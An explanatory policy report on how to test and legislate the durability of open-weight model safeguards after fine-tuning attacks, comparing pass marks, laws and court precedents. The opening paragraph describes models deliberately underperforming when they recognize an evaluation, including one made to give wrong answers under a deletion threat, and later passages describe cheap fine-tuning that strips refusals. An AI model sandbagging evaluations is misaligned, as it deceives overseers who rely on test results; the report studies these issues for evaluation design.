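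A model may also underperform on purpose. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that a model may do this when it recognizes an uplift trial. Reflection AI got Beam to give wrong answers deliberately by telling it that it would be deleted if it had advanced knowledge. Fine-tuning on correct answers should reduce this problem, which is one advantage of testing a model after tampering.

The laboratory trial suggests that a high score can overstate the danger, because novices using AI did badly in it. But the trial tested 2025 models, which are now more than a year old, so it would be unwise to dismiss a high score in 2026 because of that result. A better response is to test the model under more realistic conditions.

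Some tests have become too easy for current models. In Reflection AI's evaluation, 11 of the 13 models solved all ten DNA design tasks at least once, and only one point separated the top five on the human pathogens exam. Such tests no longer show which model is more dangerous. They can still be used to measure durability, because that requires comparing a model with an undefended version of itself, and a high score for the undefended version leaves more room to detect lost knowledge. In TAR's chemistry test, the undefended version scored only 23 points above guessing, whereas the open-weight models that Reflection AI tested scored 34 to 53 points above guessing on the same questions.

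Developers can also train a model on the benchmark's own questions. OpenAI included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions in the data it used to make gpt-oss more dangerous. That was reasonable for its purpose, but a WMDP score for the resulting model would now mean very little. A developer who wants a safeguard to pass would be tempted instead to make the model fail those particular questions.

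A safeguard built in good faith can still match its benchmark too closely. O'Brien and colleagues drew their list of 6,178 filter terms from a collection of papers that includes the sources of the WMDP questions. They used the same collection in their attack, so the attacker's material matched the questions equally well. But the low scores are evidence mainly about the subjects in that collection, and a model could still know hazardous biology that the collection doesn't cover.

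Secret questions from different sources would help. For one test, OpenAI had specialists write down laboratory instructions that they had used themselves and that weren't online, then write questions about what would happen if a step went wrong. It kept 52 sets of instructions, with three questions each. New material like this is expensive. Creating WMDP's questions and datasets cost more than $200,000, which is one reason a law shouldn't rely on a single exam.

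Testers can give a quiz to every tampered version of a model, then test the version that recovered the most on troubleshooting questions and tasks with tools, with access to a search engine. Trials with people take too long to run for every release, so they are best used to find out what scores on the cheaper tests mean. None of the trials described here did this for durability, which would require giving one group a safeguarded open-weight model that had been tampered with and another group the same model built without the safeguards.

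## Setting the pass mark and writing the test into law

A standard needs a pass mark for the score a model gets after an attack. It can compare the tampered model with the same model without safeguards, with open-weight models already available to download, or with a fixed level of ability that a regulator considers dangerous. Each option would pass some models that the others would fail.

### Three pass marks

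A standard that uses the twin limits the recovered share, for example to 20% on a four-option exam:

recovered share after attack ≤ 20%

This rewards developers whose safeguards work, and the regulator doesn't have to decide how much biology knowledge is too much. But it allows tampered models to recover more knowledge as models get stronger. If the twin scores 45%, the tampered model may score up to 29%. If the twin scores 95%, the limit rises to 39%. A weak model whose twin scores 38% would fail if it regained everything, even though its score would be below the 39% allowed for the strong model.

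The twin is also most expensive for data filtering, the kind of safeguard that has done best. A developer who uses unlearning can keep a copy of the model from before the unlearning, but one who filters the training data must train a second model from scratch on the unfiltered data. A developer could train a smaller pair instead, but small models seem to resist relearning better than large ones, so the result would probably make the filter look better than it is.

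Another option is to limit how much the release adds to what attackers can already get:

score after attack ≤ best available open-weight model's score + margin

OpenAI reasoned this way about gpt-oss. The argument for this is good, because blocking a model that is no better than those people can already download takes something useful from the public and protects nobody. But the limit can rise step by step, as Wallace and colleagues warned, and a single careless developer can raise it for everyone else. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another company would consider too dangerous to release.

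A fixed danger level ignores both the twin and the competition:

score after attack ≤ fixed level

This rule approves any model that stays below the level, even if its safeguards fail completely, which is reasonable if the level is right. Choosing the level is hard because nobody has established which exam score corresponds to real danger. A strict level could also come too late. On the pathogen exam that Reflection AI used, every open-weight model it tested beat the human experts before any tampering, so a limit at the experts' score would block most new leading models while copies of already released rivals stayed online.

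| Pass mark | Lets through | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the twin's score | Strong models that regain a small part of a lot of knowledge | Weak models whose safeguards fail |
| Margin over available models | Dangerous models, if others already match them | The first model to pull clearly ahead |
| Fixed danger level | Every model below the level, with or without a safeguard | Every model above it, even if others match it |

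A regulator could use all three for different purposes. The fixed level would decide whether a model passes, and a model whose twin stays below that level under the same attacks could skip the durability test. Buyers and researchers could use the recovered share to judge how well the safeguard worked. A developer could ask for an exemption by pointing to models that people can already download, but only those on a list the regulator had closed on a particular date, so that new releases don't gradually raise the limit.

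The rule must also specify who bears the risk of measurement error. Suppose the fixed level is 50% on a 400-question exam. If the developer has to show with 95% confidence that the model is below that level, the model must score about 46% or less to pass. If the regulator has to show with the same confidence that the model is above it, the model can score up to about 54% and still pass. That eight-point difference is as large as the effects of some safeguards.

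### An invented case

The numbers in this example are invented. Two companies release models of the same size. The first company relies on refusal training and an added defense that resists short attacks. The second filtered biology out of its training data and did little to make its model refuse. Testers attack each model with three budgets: $1 for one short fine-tuning run, $100 for 40 attempts, and $10,000 for two specialists who have four weeks and can use any public biology papers they find.

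| Model and measure | $1 | $100 | $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal model, compliance rate | 20% | 90% | 95% |
| Refusal model, biology exam | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Filtered model, compliance rate | 90% | 92% | 95% |
| Filtered model, biology exam | 30% | 42% | 62% |

The undefended versions of both companies' models comply with 95% of harmful requests and score 75% on the exam, where guessing would score 25%. After the same attacks, the best model already available complies with 95% and scores 74%.

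The twin mark allows a model to regain a quarter of the twin's exam score above guessing, or a quarter of the twin's compliance rate. The availability mark allows two points more than the best available model. The fixed level is 50% on the exam and 10% for compliance. Each cell gives the verdicts at $1, $100 and $10,000, in that order.

| Outcome | Pass mark | Refusal model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
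| Knowledge | Twin | fail, fail, fail | pass, fail, fail |
| Knowledge | Available models | pass, pass, pass | pass, pass, pass |
| Knowledge | Fixed level | fail, fail, fail | pass, pass, fail |
| Refusals | Twin | pass, fail, fail | fail, fail, fail |
| Refusals | Available models | pass, pass, pass | pass, pass, pass |
| Refusals | Fixed level | fail, fail, fail | fail, fail, fail |

With the $1 budget and the twin mark, the refusal model passes if the standard measures refusals and fails if it measures knowledge, and the filtered model does the opposite. If the standard measures knowledge and the budget is $100, the filtered model regains 34% of the lost knowledge, so it fails against its twin but passes against the fixed level. With a $10,000 budget, it fails against both.

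Whether a model passes also depends on when it is released. If the companies had released the same models a year earlier, when the best available model scored 55% on the exam, the refusal model would have failed the availability mark for knowledge at every budget, and the filtered model would have failed it at $10,000.

For anyone worried about biological weapons, the refusal model is clearly worse. For $100, an attacker gets a model that answers 90% of dangerous requests and has as much knowledge of biology as an unprotected model. A standard that counted refusals after a $1 attack and compared the result with the twin's would approve that model and reject the filtered one. A company that could choose its own test could find a favorable one, so the standard should fix the measure, the attack budget and the comparison model before anyone sees a score.

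### What the official texts require

None of the laws, bills and guidelines described here sets a public numerical limit on how much ability a tampered model may regain, but their wording favors measuring one outcome over the other.

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have imposed a duty of care to avoid an "unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm." Critical harms included mass casualties from biological weapons and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The duty extended to modified copies, so it covered what a model would let people do after tampering. A test of hazardous capability fits that duty much better than a count of refusals.

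California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, is milder. Large developers must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they assess whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk." The developer chooses the thresholds. The law excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore exclude a risk because a textbook contains similar information, but not because a rival's downloadable model provides it. This rules out the most troublesome version of the availability mark. SB 1047 had a similar exclusion.

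New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closest to requiring durability. Companies that sign it agree to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure," including fine-tuning attacks. They must also define risk tiers by model capability and decide before release whether the risk is acceptable. The code therefore covers both persisting safeguards and dangerous capability, but each company defines its own tiers and has to work out what "sufficiently" means. A signatory can also skip outside evaluation of a model that is as safe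 as certain models already assessed. This resembles the availability mark, although the reference model must meet certain conditions.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two drafts of AI 800-1, its voluntary guidance on misuse risk, in July 2024 and January 2025. Both advise developers to consider how malicious users might get around safeguards. The later draft emphasizes marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with other tools, so it points toward the availability mark.

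Federal policy in 2026 has concentrated on hacking ability. President Trump's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified process to "assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models." The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Their developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. Under the order, these provisions cannot be used to create mandatory licensing. The order has no requirements for refusals or for what happens when someone modifies a model.

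*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people, that the resulting framework would not have covered open-weight models anyway. An earlier Commerce Department rule, issued in January 2025, restricted exports of the most advanced model weights but exempted published ones because the department judged that their benefits outweighed their risks at the time. The department abandoned the rule in May 2025.

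Congress is now considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills from late 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet standards set by the government. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. In December, the leading open-weight model was 93 days behind closed ones, about a sixth of that time.

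The sponsors of SAFE had announced their plans only weeks earlier in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). A separate Senate draft, which Stan describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, but the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would leave stronger state laws in place.

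The closest thing to a durability requirement in American law is a labeling rule in California's AI Transparency Act. It requires large providers of image, video and audio generators to put a hidden label in their output that is "extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. The law doesn't include a test of how difficult removal must be. It would be a poor model for open-weight safeguards, because the feasibility clause could excuse every developer whose safeguards failed.

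### The argument over mandatory testing in 2026

Companies disagree about what the law should require. On July 24, 2026, a group led by Microsoft published a letter defending open-weight models, and 235 companies eventually signed it. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the letter, which argues that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that open weights let many researchers study a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Anthropic did not sign. Google and OpenAI signed after first holding back, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

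Good evidence supports part of that argument. Qi and colleagues needed the protected models that TAR's developers had released to show that TAR was weaker than those developers thought. But finding the weakness didn't make the copies people had already downloaded any safer, so outside scrutiny after release can't replace testing before release.

Anthropic responded three days after the letter, in a statement written by Amodei. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory testing of both open and closed models for cyber, biological and alignment risks, with an exemption for less capable models. He disputes the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model might help someone weaponize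 a virus quickly, while a defense would take years to organize.

That is an argument for a fixed danger level in biology, although Amodei doesn't propose a pass mark. If defenders need years to respond, it isn't very reassuring that a new model helps attackers only slightly more than the last one did.

Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses Anthropic in its headline of wanting to ban everything that makes these models good. Axios reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and others accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, as do many of the signatories, such as Nvidia, which sells the chips that open-weight models run on.

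Whether mandatory testing would amount to a ban depends on choices that neither side has specified. If testers examined each model only as released, an open-weight model could pass because of refusals that a dollar's worth of fine-tuning would remove. If every model had to keep refusing after a serious attack, no capable open-weight model that researchers have tested would pass, and the critics would be right to call the requirement a ban. A test of hazardous ability after tampering falls between these, since a developer could pass it by keeping that ability out of the model.

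OpenAI signed the letter and then, in September, asked Congress for mandatory rules based on capabilities, including independent assessment and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The two positions are compatible if the rules depend on what a model can do rather than on whether its weights are public.

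Some researchers doubt that restrictions on release would work at all. Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that they would push users toward unsupervised channels and leave countries without advanced chips dependent on foreign providers. Gomes also notes that fine-tuning can strip safeguards from closed models when the developer offers it as a service. In one experiment, this took ten examples and cost less than $0.20. But the developer of a closed model can inspect the training data and close the user's account.

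Gomes would rather build controls into the chips, which could record training runs and limit unapproved ones. These controls might catch someone training a large model, but they seem much less suited to an attack that costs a dollar and resembles ordinary fine-tuning. Gomes also accepts that chips already in use are a problem. Özcan and colleagues would keep release as the decision point, and would allow release only with credible evidence that developers can reduce the risks effectively. A durability test is one way to produce that evidence.

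### What courts have required of safety tests

A company that fails a legally binding test can sue, so the test has to hold up in court as well as against attackers. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Department of Transportation* (1972), carmakers challenged a federal rule that required cars to protect passengers automatically, in practice with airbags. The rule called for measuring protection by crashing cars with instrumented dummies inside. Congress had required car safety standards to be in "objective terms."

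The appeals court took this to mean that a test must be "capable of producing identical results when test conditions are exactly duplicated." Compliance also had to depend on instruments and not on the "subjective opinions of human beings." The dummy failed the first requirement because its specification was too vague about the flexibility of the neck and the construction of the head. Two dummies could both meet the specification and record different injuries in the same crash. The court sent the specification back to the agency, which adopted a more detailed design in 1973.

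A refusal test relies on a language model to judge harmful answers, much as a crash test relies on a dummy. StrongREJECT's two versions can put the same tampered model on opposite sides of a threshold, so a rule that named only "StrongREJECT" would leave the judge underspecified, as the dummy was. The rule would have to name the judge's exact version, instructions and settings. If the judge is a closed model, its owner might retire it, which could make the test impossible to repeat. A multiple-choice exam with an answer key avoids most of these problems.

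Fine-tuning creates a harder problem because the results vary with the random seed, which a real attacker can change. The rule could specify the number of runs and how to combine their results instead of fixing the seed.

American law already uses that approach for medicine bottles. The federal test for child-resistant packaging uses panels of children aged 42 to 51 months. Each child gets five minutes to open the package, then a silent demonstration, then another five minutes. At least 85% of the children must fail to open it before the demonstration, and at least 80% must not have opened it by the end. Testers start with 50 children and add more, up to 200, if the result is unclear. In the standard adult test, at least 90% of a panel aged 50 to 70 must be able to open the package and close it properly.

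Panels of children vary, but the regulation specifies the children's ages, their number, the time allowed and the pass mark. A durability standard also needs equivalents of the test's demonstration and adult panel. The demonstration is like testing a safeguard after someone has published an attack on it, and the adult panel is like checking that the safeguard hasn't ruined the model for ordinary users.

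Adaptive attacks by specialists are harder to write into law. They are the most informative part of a durability test but also the least repeatable, because two teams given the same four weeks might find different weaknesses. A sensible compromise is to let a specialist attack fail a model only if a second laboratory can reproduce it from the written record within the same budget.

The test also needs a reasonable link to the harm. In *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), an appeals court threw out a ban on a foam insulation that released formaldehyde. The Commission had based its estimate of cancer risk largely on one experiment with rats, and many of its measurements came from homes whose occupants had complained. A regulator who banned a model because of its WMDP score would face similar questions, because models can get many of the test's questions right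 from the answer options alone. Evidence from troubleshooting tests and trials with people would make a fixed pass mark easier to defend.

The twin mark has a different weakness in court. Because it measures how well a safeguard works, a company could reasonably object to failing over a weak safeguard on a model that was never dangerous. Applying the test only to models whose twins exceed the danger level would answer that objection.

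A standard can require more than today's products can achieve. In the Chrysler case, the carmakers also argued that airbags weren't ready, and the court held that the agency could require them to develop better technology. But that power, like the "objective terms" requirement, came from the car safety law. A court would judge a durability standard by the statute behind it, and Congress could write that statute to be looser or stricter.

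### Secret questions and the choice of tester

Companies are entitled to know what the law requires before the government punishes them. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), an appeals court canceled a fine because the agency hadn't given the company fair warning of how it interpreted its rules. But a durability test needs some secret questions and attacks, because developers can prepare for known ones.

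Car emissions testing offers a way to reconcile the two. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed diesel cars to recognize the official emissions test and pollute less during it. The Environmental Protection Agency then told carmakers that it might also test cars under other normal driving conditions. Officials refused to describe the extra tests in advance, but the pollution limits remained public. A durability standard could likewise publish the subjects, the format, sample questions, the attacker budget and the pass mark, and keep the real questions and some of the attacks secret. A developer that failed could have an independent expert examine the secret questions and attacks in confidence.

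The 2026 federal framework is much more secret. The benchmark is classified, and by September 10 the White House had not even published the framework, which it finalized in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Fair notice matters less while participation is voluntary, though Conner already calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. A government that attached penalties to a threshold companies couldn't see would probably lose in court.

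Carmakers test and certify their own cars, and the government later buys and tests some of them and can order a recall. That system works badly for open-weight models because nobody can recall the copies. Someone other than the developer should therefore test the model before release. SAFE would use government staff, while MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent verification organizations. Private testers might be easier to hire quickly, but if developers choose and pay them, the testers have a reason to be lenient. A regulator could assign a tester to each model and charge the developer for the work.

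A successful attack leaves the tester with a version of the model that has regained its hazardous capability, possibly before the original is public. The standard should require testers to store that version securely and then delete it, and should limit how much detail about the attack they may publish.

Foreign developers may refuse to take part in testing. Amodei argues that testing would have to be global to be effective and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons risks. Without cooperation, a government can still test a foreign model once its weights are public, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. A failing result could keep the model out of government contracts and perhaps off domestic hosting sites, but it would come too late to prevent the release.

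Export controls have the same limit. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export two of its closed models to any foreign person. The company couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled the models for all customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A developer that has published a model's weights can't shut off access like that.

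### Whether model weights are speech

A rule against publishing a file raises a free-speech question in the United States. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

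Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is, because people can read source code but nobody learns an idea by reading billions of numbers. Rozenshtein (2024) makes this argument in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* and describes weights as mainly instructions for machines. An opposing essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, and that courts should apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for a law.

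Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position between these views. It argues that many of a model's outputs aren't one person's communication to another. If ChatGPT names Paul as the best Beatle, for example, that isn't a message from anyone at OpenAI, and everyone there may disagree. The essay still accepts that some AI laws could violate the First Amendment. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) examine the same question in *Securing the Weights*, and it remains unsettled.

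The outcome a durability standard measures probably affects how well it would do under these theories. A rule requiring a model to refuse requests for hateful or misleading text would regulate the content of its answers, and people may lawfully write much of that text. A rule limiting practical help with biological weapons looks more like the DVD case, because it concerns what the model enables someone to do. A developer could also object to a knowledge test, arguing that a low score limit penalizes a model for containing biology that any journal may print. That objection is stronger against a quiz about published facts than against a test of whether the model can guide someone through a dangerous procedure.

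Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, go to court to enforce a ban, and prove that the ban is justified, and the court must rule promptly. For a durability test, the testers would have to meet a deadline. If four weeks of specialist work plus the repeat runs takes three months, the law should give them three months and treat the model as approved if they have not decided by then.

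Recent Supreme Court decisions make it risky to rely on an agency's general powers. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that the rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), for example, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear law. If Congress wants a regulator to limit what a modified model can do, it should grant that power explicitly.

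### Dividing the rule between statute and regulation

The child-resistant packaging law is a good model for the wording. Congress required packages to be "significantly difficult for children under five years of age to open" and not difficult for normal adults to use properly. It did not require packages that no child could open. A regulation sets the percentages, ages and times for the test. The government revised it in 1995 to test older adults, because younger ones had found the packages easier to open.

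That law also involved a choice something like the one between measuring refusals and measuring hazardous knowledge. It covers packages that are hard for children to open and packages from which it is hard for them to get a "toxic or harmful amount." For pills sealed one by one, the test measures how many pills a child gets to, so opening a single blister doesn't by itself count as a failure. The child has to reach the number of pills that could cause serious harm, or more than eight, whichever is lower.

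A durability statute could follow the same pattern. A hypothetical clause might read: "After any modification within the attacker budget, a covered model must not give a person substantially more practical help in causing a listed harm than the limit in the regulation allows." The statute would list the harms, name the agency, set the deadline for testing and require a yearly review. The regulation would specify the tasks, the budget, the pass mark and the version of any automatic judge.

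A clause about what the modified model can help someone do covers refusal training, unlearning and filtering alike. "The safeguard must not be removable" suggests a test of refusals. It would be nearly meaningless for a model trained on filtered data, which has no safeguard to remove in the usual sense, so an attacker who taught it the missing biology would not have removed anything. "The model must remain safe" could refer to either refusals or hazardous capability, which would leave the choice to a judge.

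Legislators may want to save time by adopting a private standard, as building codes do. A federal agency can incorporate only a particular edition of a standard into a regulation, so a new edition doesn't take effect until the agency adopts it. That delay is a serious drawback when an attack can defeat a safeguard four months after its developers publish it. The statute could let the agency add new attacks on short notice, with a comment period afterwards, while requiring the full procedure for any change to the pass mark. Developers would then know how much ability a modified model is allowed to have, even though they couldn't know every method testers would use to bring it out.
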